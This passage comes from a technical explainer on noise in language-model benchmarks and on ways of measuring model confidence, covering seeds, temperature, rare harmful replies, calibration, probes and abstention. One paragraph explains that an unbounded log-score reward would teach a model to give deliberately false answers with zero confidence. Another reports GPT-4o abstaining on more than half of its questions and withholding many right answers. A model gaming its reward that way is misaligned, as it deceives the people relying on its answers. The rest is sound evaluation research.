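Real models show a similar pattern. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated that the smallest significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, was 11 points with neither method, 8 points with either one and 2 to 4 points with both. Wang also compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that answer variance usually exceeded question variance when both models answered the same questions, so repeated answers are often worth generating.

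Most published results come from a single answer per question. Wang's rule of thumb for these results is that the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly $\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$, where $a$ is the accuracy of either model and $N$ is the number of questions. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with scores around 70%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a lead of less than 4 points could be due to chance.

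The simple formulas can also make a score look more certain than it is. They assume that questions are independent, but some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into several languages. When Miller corrected for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error roughly doubled on MGSM, a multilingual maths test, and tripled on DROP, a reading test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model gets all 30 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero, even though 30 correct answers don't show that it never makes mistakes.

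Many publications leave out error bars. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and the error bars that AI companies draw usually show one standard error. A bar extending one standard error on each side captures the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is nearly twice as wide.

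### Why temperature 0 hides the variation

Setting the temperature to 0 only hides the problem. On a true-or-false question answered in one token, a model with a 51% chance of being right will always be right at temperature 0, and one with a 49% chance will always be wrong.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature to 0 can shift variance from the answers to the questions without reducing the total. If the probabilities $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at temperature 1 the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6 (both before dividing by $N$). At temperature 0 the answer variance disappears, but the question variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and sampling more answers per question can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is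 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

Wang found this trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code. Answer variance made up most of the total variance at a temperature of 0.8, and question variance made up most of it at 0.2. The total was about the same at both temperatures.

Even at temperature 0, scores may not be repeatable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (also titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*), Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the AIME 2024 score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations. With a more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. In another group's tests, random sampling gave the same model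 a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The 9-point and 6.3-point figures are rough because each comes from about a dozen runs, but changing the hardware and batch size evidently moved the score about as much as drawing new answers.

Developers can use software that makes every run identical, but it is slower. In a test by Thinking Machines, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with such software. Identical runs are useful for tracking down a bug, but they don't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability, since each question still contributes only one of the answers the model might have given.

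### How far seeds and settings move scores

The random-sampling figure for the DeepSeek model comes from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine small open models with 20 random seeds each. A seed is the number that starts the software's random choices, so a new seed produces a new set of answers. They report a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is probably the full spread of scores, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1. In their final results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 8 points.

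That is still enough to undermine published claims of progress. Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The Open-RS developers, for example, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several maths benchmarks. Averaged over ten seeds, the original model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these improvements was significant. Another version, DeepScaleR, did show a real gain, scoring 37.0% and also improving on other benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks.

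In the same experiments, changing the temperature also moved some models' scores by up to 15 points, and running the tests on different computers moved them by up to 8. Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. One model averaged 22.2% over three seeds with one testing program and 17.7% with another. In the final results, its standard deviation between seeds was 3.2 points, so the gap between two three-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points even with the same program. The observed gap of 4.5 points is less than twice that, so it is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

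These were small models from early 2025, but newer and larger ones also vary. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each configuration 30 times, with models that included GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best reasoning strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs. Running each strategy once would therefore fail to show the better one winning nearly a quarter of the time.

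Agents work through a task in many steps, so they have more chances to go wrong. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature on the 500 software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between the best and worst run of the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be luck. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make scores more consistent. For DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, it cut the average score with one agent program from 31.4% to 20.4% and left the standard deviation at 1.0 point.

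Scores can vary much more between attempts at a single long task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another.

Even repeated answers from the finished model aren't enough to show the value of a training method, because training also involves chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating the same training with different seeds and testing each model on the same 1,000 questions. The scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of questions.

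### Average accuracy, majority vote and best of five

A tester with several answers to each question can turn them into a score in more than one way, and each way describes a different product. The table applies four of these scoring methods to the 30-question example and to two coding models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

| Score | Product it describes | Example | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral 2 |
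|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | A chatbot that answers once | 70% | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Majority of five correct | A service that shows the most common answer | 75% | not reported | not reported |
| At least one of five correct | A tool that can recognise a correct answer | 98% | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| All five correct | A service that has to work every time | 31% | 15.5% | 49.1% |

Models can be compared fairly only within a row, because comparing across rows can reverse their ranking. Devstral 2 scores far higher than DeepSWE-preview on every measure reported for both, but DeepSWE-preview's best-of-five score is higher than Devstral 2's score for getting all five attempts right.

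The best-of-five score is realistic when a computer can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language. A patient who gets five different drug doses from a model cannot check them this way, and would learn only that at least four are wrong.

Wang points out that averaging reduces the noise in a score without changing its expected value, whereas a majority vote also changes the expected value. In the example, voting raises the score by about 5 points because it nearly always corrects occasional mistakes on the easy questions. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If a model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, a majority vote among five answers is right only 16% of the time.

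### Rare harmful replies

In a safety test, an average can hide the one reply that matters. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt 1% of the time. A test that tries the prompt once will miss the problem 99% of the time. If the harmful reply has probability $r$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-r)^n$, so a 95% chance of seeing it requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

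At a harmful-reply rate of $r = 0.01$, a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply takes 299 tries, and a 99% chance takes 459. If $n$ tries produce no harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for the warning that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. Ruling out a very low rate takes many tries. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to a computer program that may fail at most once in a billion runs, and calculates that about three billion runs without a failure are needed.

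Using many different prompts doesn't remove the need to repeat runs. If each of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of a harmful reply, a single run will produce about ten harmful replies. The tester can estimate the overall rate from these, but most of the harmful replies in a second run will come from different prompts. If only one prompt has the 1% chance and the rest are safe, a single run will almost certainly produce no harmful replies.

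Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another language model classified each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the 20 tries, though some of the changes came from the judging model's own inconsistency. Verdicts on requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable, so many of the changes concern borderline requests rather than dangerous ones.

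For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen reports that a single try agreed with the verdict from many tries 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, and concludes that one try is enough at temperature 0. That is a reasonable way to find out how a model usually responds, but a request that drew 19 refusals and one harmful reply would presumably count as refused, even though safety tests are meant to find such harmful replies.

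A similar problem affects advice to stop sampling once the estimated failure rate settles. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) puts that point at about 20 to 50 tries per prompt. This works for common failures, but a failure that occurs in 1% of tries has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 tries, and the estimate would then look settled at zero.

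Much rarer replies matter once a model is in wide use, because a reply with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about a thousand times in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks without waiting for a harmful reply to appear. In most tests, they used token probabilities to calculate how likely each prompt was to produce a particular harmful text. They then ranked the ten riskiest prompts in a small test set, fitted a line to how quickly risk rose with rank, and extended it to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

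For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method is sensitive to which ten prompts rank highest, and it relies on later requests resembling the tested ones. In tests of the riskiest prompt, it underestimated the danger about a third of the time.

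## Uncertainty read from a single answer

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but every run costs money, and a user usually wants a warning about the one reply they are reading. Several measures work from a single reply, some with a short follow-up question.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | The probability of each token in the answer | A number up to 0, where 0 is most certain | Token probabilities |
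| Perplexity | The same, averaged over the answer's length | A number from 1 upwards, where 1 is most certain | Token probabilities |
| Mean token entropy | The next-token distribution at every step | Bits, where 0 is most certain | Full distributions |
| P(True) | The question, the answer and a request to judge it | A probability | The probability of one token |
| Verbalized confidence | The question and a request for a number | A percentage | Ordinary use |
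| Probe | The model's internal activations | A probability | The model's parameters, and graded answers for training |

### Token probabilities

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the $T$ tokens:

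$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr).$$

A perplexity of 5 means that, on average, each token the model wrote was as likely as one picked at random from five equally likely tokens. Mean token entropy averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over all steps, so it also takes into account the tokens the model could have written but didn't.

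Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia in one word, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. When asked for a full sentence, it writes "The capital of Australia is" with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, then chooses between the two cities with the same probabilities. At each step, a single other token has all the remaining probability.

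| | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Sentence ending in Canberra | Sentence ending in Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Log-probability | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.06 | −2.45 |
| Perplexity | 1.25 | 5.00 | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.42 bits |

The model favours Canberra equally in both formats, but the probability of the whole answer makes the sentence look much less certain than the single word. Perplexity makes the sentence look more certain, because it averages the doubtful token with five easy ones. A filter that accepted any perplexity below 2 would reject "Sydney" as a single word but accept the same mistake in a sentence. Mean token entropy can't distinguish between the two cities here, because it measures how the probability is spread over the possible tokens, whichever one is chosen. In the sentence, the first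 word contributes most to it, although the uncertainty there is only about how to begin the answer.

That first word shows the other weakness of these measures, which is that they pick up uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". If a model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.4 and a wrong amount 0.1, a reply of "$0.10" scores only 0.4, although the model gave that amount a total probability of 0.9. In a case study, Liang and colleagues found that variation in phrasing among answers with the same meaning was only weakly related to whether the answer was right, so it is mostly noise when the aim is to catch errors.

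Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested a series of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration generally improved with model size. However, replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model tended not to choose that option.

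When a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer's tokens get probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to reason. On HotpotQA the model was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 0.36, so its average probability was close to 1. Small differences in probability still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. On maths problems, a version of the model trained on maths had an AUROC of only 0.52, close to chance, so rescaling its probabilities would not have helped.

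### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) avoids the problem of wording by having the model judge its answer as a whole. After the model answers a question, a new prompt shows it the question and its proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model gives to the token for "True". The judgment takes one token however the answer is worded. The method needs one extra short call and access to that token's probability.

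Kadavath and colleagues tested the method on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school maths problems and programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and clustered around 50%. Adding twenty examples of graded answers improved the calibration more than the ranking. With these examples, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and the gap was wider for larger models. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped with short answers, but this requires sampling more than one answer.

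Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort smaller models' answers into right and wrong more easily than their own. A likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are answers to which it assigned enough probability to write them. The confidence scores that Terven and colleagues had to rescale also came from asking a model to judge its own answers.

### What post-training does to confidence

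Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, changes the probabilities these measures rely on. The charts described earlier from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are the best-known early evidence that this can harm calibration.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing a year earlier and thought it unsurprising, since reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also found that simply recomputing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three different tests. With two options, this turns 0.95 into 0.76. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a temperature of 4.1 for GPT-4o, which would turn 0.95 into 0.67. After this correction the calibration error was 0.046 and the AUROC 0.90, so post-training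 had made GPT-4o's probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a change of temperature couldn't repair. Damani and colleagues' results look like an example, though they concern stated confidence rather than token probabilities. They trained their Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then asked it to state its confidence along with its answers. On HotpotQA its AUROC was 0.50, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with 63% accuracy would get the same figures by claiming 100% confidence every time, and rescaling that constant value would not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

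Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. This holds for kinds of questions the model was not trained on, where the average calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after it. On HotpotQA, the training dataset, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model answered more questions correctly while its confidence stayed the same.

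### Confidence stated as a number

Verbalized confidence is the only one of these measures that works with any chatbot, and researchers have tested it more than the others on recent models. The results range from excellent to useless, depending on the model and the questions.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. The questions covered calculation, spatial puzzles, the exact words of well-known books and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would have earned a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five of the models did worse than random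 guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

A model that is usually right can still score worse than a guesser. One that answered 70% of the questions correctly and always claimed to be certain would score 0.30. A good score also partly reflects accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence for every answer. Varying its confidence improved the score by only 0.040. A human volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, which is an improvement of 0.103 by the same calculation. One person is a weak basis for comparison, but this person's confidence was much more informative than a comparison with the best models' scores would suggest.

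GPT-5's Brier score improved somewhat with more reasoning, from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The larger model in each generation also scored better than the smaller one, though accuracy probably accounts for part of both differences.

Other tests of recent models also show overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions as an agent, sometimes with the relevant evidence buried. When the evidence was buried, 118 of the 123 answers in the published breakdown came with a confidence of at least 90. Their average confidence was 98.4, but only 81% were right. Of the five answers with lower confidence, one was right. Low confidence was therefore a useful warning, but it would have flagged only four of the model's 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence scores and was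 better calibrated.

A filter's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the answers near the top of the confidence scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in mathematical proofs and rate their confidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an overall calibration error of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13. But among answers with the highest rating, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. A user could have taken GPT-5.2's highest rating almost at face value, which the overall figures don't show. The older Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task but had an overall error of 0.27.

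On easy trivia, stated confidence can separate right from wrong answers very well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 TriviaQA questions and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 after correcting mistakes in the answer key. The models made only nine and eight errors, so a single confident mistake could have lowered either figure by about a tenth. The success also didn't extend to longer text. When the models rated their confidence in individual claims in biographies, they were only modestly less confident in claims that sources contradicted than in claims that sources supported.

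The confidence score also depends on how the model is asked for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to move 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. A developer who sets a threshold with one prompt should therefore keep using that prompt.

A model asked for its confidence as a percentage may not base the number on the work it has just done. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) gave four sets of maths problems to models that reason about images, then hid increasing portions of their reasoning before asking for their confidence. If the models had been checking their steps, their confidence should have collapsed as the steps disappeared, but it fell only modestly and rose again when all of the reasoning was hidden. Such confidence may reflect how hard the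 question looks, which can still predict errors on average but can't reveal a mistake in a particular solution.

### Reading the activations

A probe bypasses the model's words. To train one, a researcher has the model answer a few thousand questions, grades the answers and records the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the question or answer. These form a list of numbers $h$. The simplest probe gives each number a weight, adds them up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

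$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $c$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Scoring an answer then takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a more powerful version of this method, adjusting the whole model along with the added output. The output estimated the probability that the model would get a question right before the model answered it. For training, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They tested the 52-billion-parameter version on trivia and four other tasks, then tested again after training on every task except GSM8K.

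| Test questions | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.87 / 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.99 / 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 / 0.43 | 0.85 / 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 / 0.16 | 0.88 / 0.11 |
| GSM8K (never in training) | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.12 |

The trivia-trained version ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its scores were poorly calibrated. On story completion it gave low scores to nearly everything, and a constant score of 0.5 would have produced a better Brier score (0.25). Training on a wider range of tasks helped even on GSM8K, which neither version had been trained on, though the scores there went from underconfident to overconfident.

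Such a score carries some information about the particular model, beyond how hard the question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested two models of similar ability trained on different data, and each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Simple probes can do much worse. Damani and colleagues trained one on the final layer of their reasoning model. It had an AUROC of 0.55 and a calibration error of 0.10 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.53 and 0.38 on six other datasets. The probe had learned roughly how often the model was right on HotpotQA and predicted that same rate on the other datasets, where the model's accuracy was different.

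Liang and colleagues asked where inside a model the best evidence of uncertainty lies. In the models they studied, each component adds an update to a list of numbers called the hidden state, which passes from layer to layer. The last hidden state determines the next-token distribution, and grouping the resulting texts by meaning gives a distribution over answers. Each of these four quantities, starting with the updates, can be used to calculate the next, so information about correctness may be lost along the way but cannot be gained. To measure the loss, they trained classifiers on features of each quantity to predict whether answers were right. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of their three models.

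| Where the features come from | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

Going deeper helped only a little, and the gains for the other two models were mostly smaller. The extra information was most useful for errors the model made confidently, which are the hardest to catch by other means.

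Each row's features include those of the rows below it, so even the classifier in the top row had information from 20 sampled answers. Adding information from inside the model to sampling raised AUROC by about four points at best. These results don't show how well the hidden state would do by itself, so they don't show that a probe can replace sampling.

### Whether models act on their confidence

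A number may predict a model's errors without the model using anything like it. Kumaran and colleagues, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested whether models do use something like it by letting them abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% of them right when it had to answer. They then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

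GPT-4o now answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Its earlier confidence, taken from rescaled token probabilities, was a far better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily the answer could be looked up. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The prediction was still loose, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit.

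GPT-4o also abstained rather badly. It declined to answer more than half of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, about five points higher than without abstention. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it withheld about 337 right answers to avoid about 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least one and a half times the credit for a right one. Because the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, a filter based on them would have chosen much better.

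Correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened in the open model Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model favoured its answer over abstaining by a wide margin and 25 on which the margin was narrow, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so. The abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, and at the strongest settings it rose to 66.5% in one direction and fell to 7.0% in the other. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, falling from 59.2% to 53.7% as the model answered more.

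The intervention clearly changed the model's behaviour, but it is less clear that it changed the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by comparing the answer with the option to abstain, so the difference between the groups may partly encode a readiness to answer. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to probability moving from abstaining to the real answers. But under greedy decoding the model abstains exactly when abstaining is the most probable option, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain. Building the direction from questions with no option to abstain would have made the test stricter.

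In a last experiment, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the right point. With a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o should have answered until the threshold passed 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at about 46%. Gemma largely ignored the instruction until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that worked best. Open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer, depend on models following this sort of instruction.

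Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. These ratings correlated only weakly with the token probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4) and were worse than them at identifying right answers, but each measure helped predict abstention even when the other was known. In Gemma, probes could recover much of both measures from the activations just before the answer. The same activations predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the token probabilities. On these obscure questions, the activations therefore held more information than the output about the model's confidence, but no more about whether its answer was right.

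### Training models to report their confidence

If models state their confidence badly because nobody rewarded them for stating it well, training should help. Damani and colleagues changed the reward to the sum described earlier, a point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence $q$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

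A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64.

Some proper scores would not work in place of the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer given with confidence $q$ and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, and it has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly given with a confidence of 50%, would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately false answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0, so the model would learn to give false answers to hard questions. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper score avoids this if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

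They trained the Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they first removed one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. The table compares the trained model with the original model, with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a second full-sized model trained only to judge the first one's answers.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
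|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets it halved the error compared with ordinary training, but the remaining error averaged 21 points, which is too large for anyone to take the model's confidence percentages literally. On those datasets the model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in different runs, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

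Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without it, the calibration error was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis barely helped (its calibration errors were 0.34 and 0.39), so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

Another approach is fine-tuning on examples, which customers can do on some closed models. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right and used that rate, with a little random noise, as the target for the model's stated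 confidence. For example, if answers that appeared in nine of ten samples were right 60% of the time, the target would be about 0.6. The sampling is needed only for training. Afterwards, the model states its confidence along with a single answer.

Before training, both models gave nearly every answer a confidence of 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95. Training cut GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error from 0.61 to 0.05 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.75 to 0.04 on GSM8K and from 0.41 to 0.08 on TriviaQA. AUROC also rose, for example from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K, while accuracy stayed about the same.

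The gains were smaller in new fields. After training on all three datasets together, the calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones, but it rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The AUROC improved by four to six points on each of these three test sets.

The skill also didn't carry over to comparing questions. Steyvers and colleagues gave the trained model two questions and asked which it was more likely to answer correctly. It did no better than before training, though learning to judge its chances on single questions should have made this easy. Training on comparisons didn't improve its percentages for single questions either. Training on both tasks together helped GPT-4.1 mini with both, but it left Llama worse at comparing questions than training on comparisons alone did.

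Using the raw level of agreement as the target, without adjusting it for accuracy, gave an equally good AUROC but raised the calibration error on familiar questions to between 0.23 and 0.40. The ability to rank answers therefore came entirely from the model's consistency with itself, and the graded answers only corrected the scale.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, found much the same when they trained models on accuracy directly. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which let them calculate exactly how likely a model was to pick the right option. They trained a copy of each model, with a probe at its end, to predict that probability before answering. On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy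 averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the percentages the untrained models stated.

They then compared the predictions with output consistency, which is 1 when a model always picks the same option and 0 when it picks all options equally often:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's choices and $M$ is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each. Its consistency is 0.79 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.94 if the favourite is right and 0.02 if it is not. A score that tracks consistency can't tell these two cases apart.

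This is largely what happened on medical questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was much too high on questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

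Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the test questions differed from the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training ones, while the medical and scientific test questions came from separate fields such as ophthalmology and philosophy. When the researchers gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, these models' confidence followed consistency too. Across individual questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the confidence was to consistency and the further from accuracy.

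For familiar kinds of questions, the model had apparently learned which ones it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer might from its record. That knowledge appeared late in training and didn't transfer to unfamiliar kinds. Consistency can be used as a signal for any question, so it appeared early and worked for all kinds. It remains a useful guide for a model that is usually right, but it doesn't help with mistakes the model makes every time. Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, since it can hold a false belief from its training data as firmly as a true one.

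Liang and colleagues' finding that hidden states help most with confident errors seems to suggest the opposite. The two results are compatible if hidden states help only when graded examples of similar questions are available. Neither study settles the question for the largest models. Yax and colleagues trained small models that were compressed to save memory and not allowed to reason before answering. A model that works through a problem has more chances to detect an error in its first answer.

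## Uncertainty read from repeated answers

The simplest confidence score based on repeated answers is agreement, the share of those answers that match the one shown to the user. If the chatbot answers "Paris" and six of ten further samples are also "Paris", the agreement is 0.6.

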